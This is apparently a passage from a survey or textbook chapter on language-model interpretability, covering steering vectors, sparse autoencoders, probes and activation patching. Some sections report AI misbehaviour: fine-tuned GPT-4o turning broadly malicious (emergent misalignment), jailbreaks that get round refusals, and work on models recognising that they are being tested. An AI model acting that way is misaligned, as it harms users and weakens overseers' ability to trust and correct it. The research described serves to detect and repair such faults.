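One can also train a vector directly to change the model's output. This method adds a vector w to the activation at every token and, with the model's weights fixed, adjusts w by gradient descent until the model assigns high probability to a set of responses that contain the concept. But the training doesn't require w to resemble the change that occurs inside the model when the concept comes up naturally, so w may produce the right words through computations the model doesn't normally use.

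Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to prevent this with ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, w, to both detect and steer. During training, the method projects each token's activation onto w to get a reading, and sets negative readings to zero. It then multiplies w by the average of the few largest readings and adds the result to the activations. Training rewards the model for producing the desired responses and penalises all but those largest readings, which pushes w to respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest.

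### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation x and computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the *encoder*. It gives each latent a score, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. The resulting list z is the *sparse code*. The second line is the *decoder*, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent. The code is much longer than the activation. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) used 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 entries, and at most 256 latents could be active for any token.

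Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder scores each latent by projecting the activation onto that latent's direction. The activation (3, 5) gives scores of 3, 5 and 5.8. If the SAE can keep only one latent, it keeps the third and reconstructs the activation as 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), which leaves an error of (−0.48, 0.36).

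Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared error small over millions of activations while keeping the code sparse. There are three common ways to enforce sparsity:

- **L1** adds λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values to the loss. This pushes small values to zero but also shrinks the large ones. If an activation has length 5 along a single latent's direction and λ is 1, the SAE does best by reporting 4.5.
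- **TopK** keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't shrink the values it keeps, but it gives every token the same budget, however simple or complicated the text is.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent. Scores below the threshold become zero and the others pass through unchanged. The loss includes a penalty on the number of active latents, so that number can vary between tokens.

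The investigator also has to choose the number of latents, called the *width*, and how many of them may be active, called k. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, varied both in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, a small older language model. At the largest width, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89, but rare latents became less dependable. On average over the widths, the chance that an active rare latent stayed active when the text was reworded fell from about 65% to 50%. Changing the width made little difference. Under TopK, a latent near the cutoff can become inactive because another latent's score rose slightly, even if its own score barely changed. So the setting with the best reconstruction can be a poor choice for someone who wants a dependable reading of a rare concept.

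A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE has found the right directions either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations from known features, so they could check whether SAEs recovered them. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

The error also matters for steering, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the model's computation even if no latent is changed. The usual fix is to save the error, set the chosen latent to a new value, decode, and add the error back. In the example above, raising the third latent from 5.8 to 10 makes the decoder output (6, 8), and adding the error gives (5.52, 8.36). Adding 4.2 times the latent's direction to the original activation gives the same result, so steering with an SAE latent is ordinary steering with a direction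 found by the SAE.

Each latent has encoder weights that are separate from its decoder direction, for the same reason that the best direction for reading a concept differed from the difference of means. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the decoder direction to represent the latent, because the encoder weights may partly reflect whatever helps separate the latent's signal from everything else.

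### From latent to label

A trained SAE provides a long list of unlabelled directions. To label a latent, researchers run the model over a lot of text and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. They give these to a language model, along with passages where the latent is inactive, and ask what the first set has in common. To score the label, they show a language model new passages and ask it to predict from the label how active the latent will be on each. A high correlation between predicted and actual values means the label is informative.

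Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that averaging these scores over all latents can mislead. An SAE could have mostly latents that each respond to one specific pair of words, and a few others that do nearly all the reconstruction of activations. The many trivial latents would give it an excellent average, even though most of the latents active on any given sentence would be unintelligible. They recommend weighting each latent by how often it is active.

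Labelling this way is slow for a large SAE, and it describes the text that activates a latent, not what the latent does to the output. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to label a latent from its decoder direction alone. They add the direction to the model's own activations while it answers a fixed prompt. With their largest model (27 billion parameters), the best version agreed with the existing label for 56% of a broad sample of well-labelled latents. Agreement depended heavily on model size and layer, and was below 10% in the later layers of the smallest model. The training labels also came from top-activating text, so agreement with such labels can't show that the new ones are more accurate. Labels from either method can be wrong, so an investigator should treat them as guesses to test.

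Excitement about SAEs began in 2023, when researchers at Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham trained them on small language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that the latents, unlike polysemantic neurons, had short descriptions such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to much larger models. Anthropic also released a chatbot with a raised latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it bring up the bridge whatever the question. These demonstrations showed that some latents track concepts and affect outputs, but they did not compare SAEs with simpler ways of getting the same result.

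### AxBench

Wu and colleagues made that comparison for 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open language models from Google. They took the concepts from published labels of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly tracked it. For the labelled methods, another language model wrote responses that contained the concept, and ordinary responses served as negatives. Each concept had 144 examples in total, which cost less than a cent to produce.

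They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some passages without the concept were deliberately hard to classify, such as those that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1 but 0 if any rating is 0. The table gives averages over the four layers.

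| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Steering vector trained by gradient descent | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
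| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |

The SAE's poor detection score is mostly due to how its latents were labelled. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick the latent that best separated them, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE usually had a latent that could detect the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the one labelled with that concept. The detection task was also rather easy, since counting words did about as well as the best latent. It therefore provides little evidence about concepts that lack a distinctive vocabulary, which may include "plural subject".

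The latents that were better at detection were no better at steering, so better labels do not explain the steering scores. The probe matched the difference of means at detection but scored less than half as high at steering. The two-dimensional example would lead us to expect this, though Wu and colleagues did not test whether correlated noise was the cause. The vector trained by gradient descent did worst, even though it was trained directly to change the output.

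The difference of means beat the SAE latent in only 59% of comparisons, and none of the directions came close to prompting. Prompting is therefore the better way to make a model talk about a topic such as baseball. A direction is more useful for learning what happens inside the model, or when the investigator is trying to discount the prompt's influence.

### Probes on difficult data

Perhaps SAEs would do better where labelled data are poor. A probe with thousands of free weights and only a few examples can easily fit a chance pattern, whereas a probe limited to a handful of meaningful latents has fewer such patterns to fit. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from whether a named person plays basketball to whether one sentence implies another. To build an SAE probe, they picked the latents, usually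 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them.

They asked what an SAE would add for someone who already had the standard methods. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its performance on test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. If they had instead tried many SAEs and reported whichever did best on the test set, its result would have been partly luck.

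With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Validation data can't be trusted to choose a method when labels are corrupted or when the test data differ from the training data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe did no better on average in either case.

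In one of the failures, a latent that seemed to represent living rooms identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. The latent therefore tracked an English phrase more than the idea of a living room.

The study also shows how much the result depends on which probes the SAE probes are compared with. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes' win rate over probes that read only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole passage too, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

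### Google DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues chose a task with more practical importance, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with *jailbreaks*, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusal. They tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. They also included requests that look harmful but aren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

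An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream had an AUROC above 0.99 even on this unfamiliar data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite from a probe built out of meaningful parts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap.

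Part of the loss occurred because the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent before anyone chose any latents. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUROC on unfamiliar data about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activation. The rest may have occurred because the model represents harmful intent as one unit that the SAE failed to learn. Alternatively, the model may have no such unit. In that case, even a perfect SAE would need many latents, and the ordinary probe finds a mixture that is useful to people but that the network doesn't represent as one unit. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the probe is the better detector either way.

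After these and similar results, the team judged that the field had over-invested in SAEs and made fundamental research on them a lower priority, though it did not abandon them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team would stop aiming to understand a model completely and would choose methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks. One of his examples was work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

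Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these probing experiments don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even a perfect decomposition might not help a classifier restricted to a few latents, because the classes people define may depend on many of the network's units. One of the DeepMind authors answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAE had missed important concepts. Marks seems right that the result is weak evidence about decomposition, though it is stronger evidence about which method to use for detecting harmful requests.

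### Looking for concepts nobody has named

In all of these tests the researchers knew the concept beforehand, and Peng and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs did worse. Training a probe requires examples labelled for a known concept, so a probe doesn't help someone who wants to find out which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE supplies a list of candidates, which may include a familiar concept, such as "surprise", that the researcher didn't know to look for.

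While preparing their own test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training any of the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent result.

Ordinary probes can also make such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to find that, in a dataset of human and machine-written text, the machine's passages more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. The SAE's advantage is that it can separate several such cues, which a probe mixes into one direction.

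The SAE had a clearer advantage on a second dataset, which consisted of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent's output often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where it did were in fact ungrammatical. By a majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels in the dataset were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels, which had presumably learned some of the mistakes. On the whole dataset, the two were about equally accurate.

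Marks sees more value in sparse autoencoders when people know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that isolate it. If every available plural sentence is also long, for example, the data don't determine whether a probe trained on them should track number or length. Someone who reads the labels of the autoencoder's latents could remove the ones for length. Marks and others had used this approach to stop a classifier of people's occupations from relying on gender, without any data labelled for gender. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

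### Later comparisons

Jørgensen and Hansen gave the most direct answer to AxBench in May 2026. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They removed rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the output, and then kept the 50 best matches on each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

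This shows that some SAE latents steer much better than the AxBench average, but not that SAEs would have matched LoRA on the AxBench concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents and kept those with a clear match, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and had to find a direction for each. The tags also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them as well. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent and presented this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

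Their method uses labels to choose among directions that an SAE found without them. Morise combines labels and SAEs in another way, to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or about alternatives. For each of seven kinds, Morise collected at least 10,000 examples and recorded how often each latent was active. Morise then built a steering vector from a limited set of latents, chosen to move activation frequencies towards those of the desired kind. At the best steering strength, the model asked the intended kind of question more than 90% of the time for four of the seven kinds, and about 60 to 70% for the others. On a second model, the method worked better than prompting for five of the seven kinds.

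So an SAE-based method can beat a prompt on a narrow task. But the other steering method in the comparison also used an SAE, so the result doesn't show whether the SAE was necessary. With 10,000 labelled examples of each kind, the difference of means would be the obvious alternative to try.

### Choosing a route

For "plural subject", labelled examples are clearly the better choice. The investigator can write them in an afternoon, and pairs that differ only in the number of the subject remove most of the unwanted differences. A probe is a good way to find where in the sentence the model loses the information that the subject is plural. For pushing the model towards "are", the difference of means is safer, or a vector trained to both detect and steer if there is time to train one. A large angle between the probe and the difference of means is a warning that the direction that reads the concept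 best may not be the one to change, so the angle is worth computing.

An SAE makes more sense when the model gets some sentences wrong and nobody can say what they have in common. The investigator can run it on the failures and on similar successes, rank the latents by how much their average activation differs, and read the passages that activate the top ones. If the passages for one latent suggest, say, that the failures involve a nearby noun inside a place name, the investigator can write labelled examples of that and compute a direction in the usual way. This takes little effort if a public SAE exists for the model, as it does for several versions of Gemma and Llama. Otherwise the investigator has to train one first, which took Morise 77 million activations for a single layer. If the suspected fault is in the data, this training may be unnecessary, because Smith and colleagues note that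 an SAE for a different model can reveal the fault just as well.

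## Testing what a direction means and what it does

Suppose a researcher finds a direction whose value is higher for "The keys to the cabinet" than for "The key to the cabinet". The direction may track plural subjects only in the sentences used to find it, or in new sentences too. Adding it to the activations may make the model write "are". The model may already use it to choose the verb, and it may even be one of the units the model computes with. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before, and researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

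*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Observations show that two things go together, and interventions show that changing one changes the other. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but they may not be *the* refusal mechanism.

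| Claim about a "plural subject" direction | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks the concept | Compare its values for plural and singular sentences that are otherwise alike | It may track a quirk of those sentences |
| One can read the concept from it on new data | Fix the direction and threshold, then try new nouns and misleading cases such as "The key to the cabinets" | Later layers may ignore it |
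| Pushing along it changes behaviour | Steer, compare with equally large random changes, and check unrelated tasks | The push may work by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| The network normally uses it | Remove it or swap in its value from another sentence, and check that the effect passes through the usual components | It may mix several units |
| It is a unit of the computation | Show that it is unique, indivisible and part of a complete list | Tests of a single direction can't establish this |

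An average effect over many sentences also doesn't explain a particular failure. To find out whether a weak plural signal caused one wrong "is", the investigator has to rerun that sentence with a stronger signal.

### Ablation, patching and steering

There are three common ways to change an activation h along a direction v of length one, and all of them have the form

h′ = h + (τ − v·h) v

The projection v·h is the current value along the direction v, and τ is the value the investigator wants instead. The formula changes h only along v.

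*Ablation* removes the direction's contribution. Setting τ to zero gives h′ = h − (v·h)v. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and let a plural sentence have the activation (2, 1). The projection is 2, so ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. But zero isn't always neutral. If plural sentences had projections near 6 and singular ones near 4, zero would be far outside the normal range. Setting τ to the average, 5, would remove the information about number while keeping the projection within that range.

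*Activation patching* takes τ from another input. The investigator runs the model on the plural sentence and saves the activation, then runs it on the singular sentence and replaces the projection with that of the saved activation. If the singular sentence has the activation (1, −2), its projection is −1, and raising the projection to 2 changes the activation to (2.8, 0.4). The patch has worked if the model now prefers "are". The investigator can also patch a whole attention head or layer by replacing its entire activation.

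*Steering* adds a fixed amount c to the existing value along v, so h′ = h + cv. With c = 4, the plural activation (2, 1) becomes (4.4, 4.2). For a sparse autoencoder latent, the investigator uses the latent's value in place of v·h and its decoder direction in place of v.

Ablation can miss a direction that the model does use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that a second pathway may carry the same information, so removing either pathway alone has no effect. Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large enough push along a direction that normally does nothing can change behaviour. Steering one task successfully also doesn't show that a vector is specific to that task, since researchers have found a single vector that steers four tasks.

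### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching thousands of neurons or latents one at a time takes thousands of runs. *First-order attribution* estimates all the effects at once. Let m be the margin, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Then

m(h′) − m(h) ≈ ∇m(h) · (h′ − h)

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin, used here as TCAV uses the gradient of a class score. A single backward pass through the network gives it at every location. If the margin rises by 0.5 for each unit along v, and a patch would raise the projection by 3, the estimated effect is 1.5.

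The estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the projection p. If the margin is instead ReLU(p − 1), its slope at p = −1 is zero, so attribution predicts no effect, but patching p to 2 raises the margin by 1. The investigator should therefore run the real patch for the leading candidates and for a few with low estimates.

*Direct logit attribution* takes even less compute. It multiplies a latent's value a by how far its direction d points towards one answer rather than the other, which gives a d·(u_are − u_is), where each u is a token's vector at the final readout. This leaves out the effects of later layers, so a latent that acts only through a later attention head can score zero. Both kinds of attribution are best for making a shortlist of latents, as in the real fault traced in the next section.

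### Labels and effects

Any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow, so investigators usually compare an intervention with one that uses a random direction of equal length. They should also check unrelated tasks for side effects and test the intervention on prompts that were not used to choose the direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues add replacement values that occur naturally, and *null edits*, which should change nothing and so can expose a mistake in the procedure.

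*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applies several of these controls to the usual way of labelling latents. Researchers normally name a latent after the passages that activate it most, then steer it at one typical strength to confirm the name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength in both directions, steered several latents together, and compared the results with random directions.

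One latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. Researchers asked the model questions about its own nature, such as whether it was sentient. Without steering, 87.5% of its answers contained a disclaimer. Steering the latent down to −1,000 cut this to 3.1%, as the label would suggest. Steering it up should have produced at least as many disclaimers as no steering, but at +500 only 34.4% of answers had one, and at +1,000 none did. At +500 the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead.

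However, most of the answers at +500 were badly repetitive. Only 12 of 96 passed a strict check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard detectors, which look for loops and very short outputs, detected no damage. The Qwen result could therefore be partly due to a breakdown in the model's output rather than a second meaning of the direction.

A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Steering it to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, which fits its label. But steering also raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, with 89% of answers passing the strict check, and nothing in the label suggests this effect. The label describes when the latent is active, so anyone who reads it as a description of what the latent causes will be partly wrong.

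It is hard to say how common this is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents and found no other coherent switch, but the strengths that changed the style of Qwen's answers had usually already damaged the text.

An experiment with three Qwen latents shows why the choice of control matters. Pushing any one of them down to −500 left cooking recipes and car instructions intact, but pushing all three down together sometimes produced recipe-like text with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the length and angle of the activations by about as much.

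The random directions also made the vocabulary about a third less varied. So Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five other sets of three active latents, matched for size. None of the 360 responses contained the codes, though every set caused more looping than the original three. The codes therefore depend on which latents one pushes, not just on how hard. The result is weaker evidence that the three latents are necessary for recipes, because steering subtracts the same amount whether or not a latent is active, so it can subtract far more than the latent contributed.

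### Predicting errors and correcting them

A direction can predict a model's mistakes without causing them. It might track difficult questions, which the model gets wrong for many reasons. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with two Gemma 3 models. They measured the margin between the correct letter's score and the highest score among the wrong letters, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

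Probes using up to 1,000 latents at the end of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of about 0.72. But many latents seemed to track the format or topic of the question. Some, for example, depended on which letter was correct or on the wording of the prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues filtered these out, along with latents that were rarely active or gave inconsistent evidence, which cut one pool of candidates from 81,304 to 2,205. They ranked the rest by how well each predicted errors and used direct logit attribution to choose 55 for intervention.

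They then set each latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. On the tokens of the question and the answer options, changing the chosen latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average, ignoring sign, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active latents. Changing the chosen latents corrected 0.19% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the random ones. Over 41,280 interventions on the chosen latents, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong.

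At the last token of the prompt, the random latents moved the margin by 0.237, more than the 0.154 from the chosen latents. Without the random latents as a comparison, 0.154 might have looked like evidence that the chosen latents had a special role there.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding latents behind false answers. Intervening on its latents moved the margin much more, by 1.76 on average, but 3,650 interventions corrected only 5 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. About 95% of the latents it relied on failed the format and topic filter. So a latent can predict errors and strongly affect the scores without being useful for correcting answers.

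The comparison is not quite even, because the probes combined up to 1,000 latents while each intervention changed one. Many latents acting together could still cause the errors. But the audit does show that a latent's ability to predict errors is a poor reason to expect that changing it will fix them.

### A patch that works by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch along a direction can succeed by a route the model doesn't normally use. This can happen even though the patched-in value comes from the model itself, which makes patching look safer than steering.

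Part of a network might have two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second would strongly affect the verb if it changed, but it is always 0. A plural sentence therefore has the state (1, 0) and a singular one (0, 0). Patching either coordinate alone from the plural sentence into the singular one has no effect on the verb. Patching the first changes the state to (1, 0), but nothing reads that coordinate, and patching the second leaves the state unchanged because it is 0 in both sentences.

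Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The plural state has a projection of 1/√2 on it and the singular state has 0. The patched state is therefore

(0, 0) + (1/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The second coordinate is now 0.5, a value it never takes in normal use, and the verb changes. The diagonal is linked to the concept through the first coordinate and affects the output through the second. Patching both coordinates in full would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, so patching one direction can have an effect that patching the whole space containing it does not.

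In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues built, a third coordinate carries the real signal. The plural state is (1, 0, 1) and the singular state is (0, 0, 0). The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so it is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The diagonal patch changes the singular state to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which makes the output 1, the same as for a plural subject. Nobody could tell this patch from a patch of the third coordinate by looking only at the output.

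This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on anything later. Some of these directions will track the concept. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along information about which name came first, and that the MLP layer between these heads contributes very little.

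They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as desired. They ran it on the neurons of that MLP layer and on the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names, where 100% means the average gap is zero.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
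|---|---|---|
| Direction among the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main later heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect after the removal of a part that should have made no difference, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. The search also found a stronger MLP direction after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, so it can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

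The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores a fact. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes one MLP matrix to make a model say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In many layers of a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, and this too depended on the part of the direction that can't reach the output. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. So a successful repair is weak evidence about where the fault was.

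### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, disagree with the word "illusion" and see these cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. A network's activations vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a part that can't affect the output.

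They illustrate this with the third coordinate of the toy network, which carries the signal by design. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector changes the output by 0.2 instead of 1, so the test seems to reject a direction agreed to be faithful.

This argument depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. If we scale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' code did, the patch changes the output by the full 1. According to the reply, rescaling should widen the discrepancy, but here it removes it. Rescaling doesn't make the test useful in the toy network, though, because the diagonal then passes too. The output is a single number, so only one direction can reach it, and the test turns every direction that has an effect into that one. A real MLP layer writes to hundreds of dimensions, so the test can tell directions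 apart there.

The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. When the researchers who wrote it repeated the search, the MLP direction changed the answer as intended in about 4% of cases and the residual-stream direction in about 70%. They interpret the 4% result as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the gap between two scores can shrink by half without changing any answer, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues address this concern in their paper, where they note that several components usually share a signal, so one that closes half the gap is important. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and the researchers behind the reply argue that such a direction probably wouldn't work for others.

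Wu and colleagues concede that directions like the MLP one will be common, and they call the original paper extremely valuable. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the diagonal look like the faithful direction and the faithful one look like a mixture. Calling the diagonal's route unused requires treating the network's components as real boundaries. There is some reason to do so in a transformer, because the nonlinearity gives the MLP neurons their own axes.

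The route a patch takes may not matter if the goal is only to control the verb, but explaining why the model wrote "is" requires knowing which route was active when it did.

### Checking the route

Patches often produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They found such departures with mean-difference patches, sparse autoencoders and DAS. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but not if it activates a hidden pathway.

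Liu and Chen (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' normal answers did not change. One task tested subject-verb agreement, with phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

DAS often found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of successful patches on a task about choosing "he" or "she". On the agreement task, they did so in at most about 7% of successful patches in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't show how often hidden pathways arise naturally, because Liu and Chen made the planted ones strong enough to be useful.

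On the pronoun task, measuring how far a patch moved an activation from natural ones was worse than guessing at catching such patches, since patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen had more success when they reran each patch while keeping every later neuron within the range it takes when the model gives the same answer naturally. If the model's preference for the answer disappeared, the patch had relied on abnormal activity. This test worked well unless every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual.

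In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred a search from using the usual direction, about 30% of its successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons, though nobody can confirm that those successes used the wrong mechanism. The test also missed nearly all the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so it can't rule out such pathways in the unmodified models.

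Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers computed for a token has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. Repeating a patch in different settings also helps. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports how far its patches moved the activations, and repeats the patches at five depths and on three kinds of prompt. To explain the results, a hidden pathway would have to produce the same pattern in all of these settings.

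Even a patch that follows the normal route may not isolate a unit. If the model had separate units for plural nouns and plural pronouns, a direction halfway between them could track plural subjects and change the verb through the usual components. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. To test whether the model has one unit or two, the investigator could ablate the part of the activation that responds to nouns and try sentences that begin with "they". If a single unit handles all plural subjects, verb agreement should get worse in those sentences too.

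## Tracing a fault from symptom to repair

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe how they used a sparse autoencoder to trace the fault and repair it.

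The team first checked how general the fault was. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer, in any of the fields, made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. For example, when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the ordinary GPT-4o listed freelance work first, while a version trained on wrong answers about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

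To measure the fault, the team gave each model 44 open-ended prompts and had another copy of GPT-4o grade the answers. The *misalignment score* is the percentage of answers that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. The team replaced incoherent answers with new ones and read a sample of answers from every model they called misaligned.

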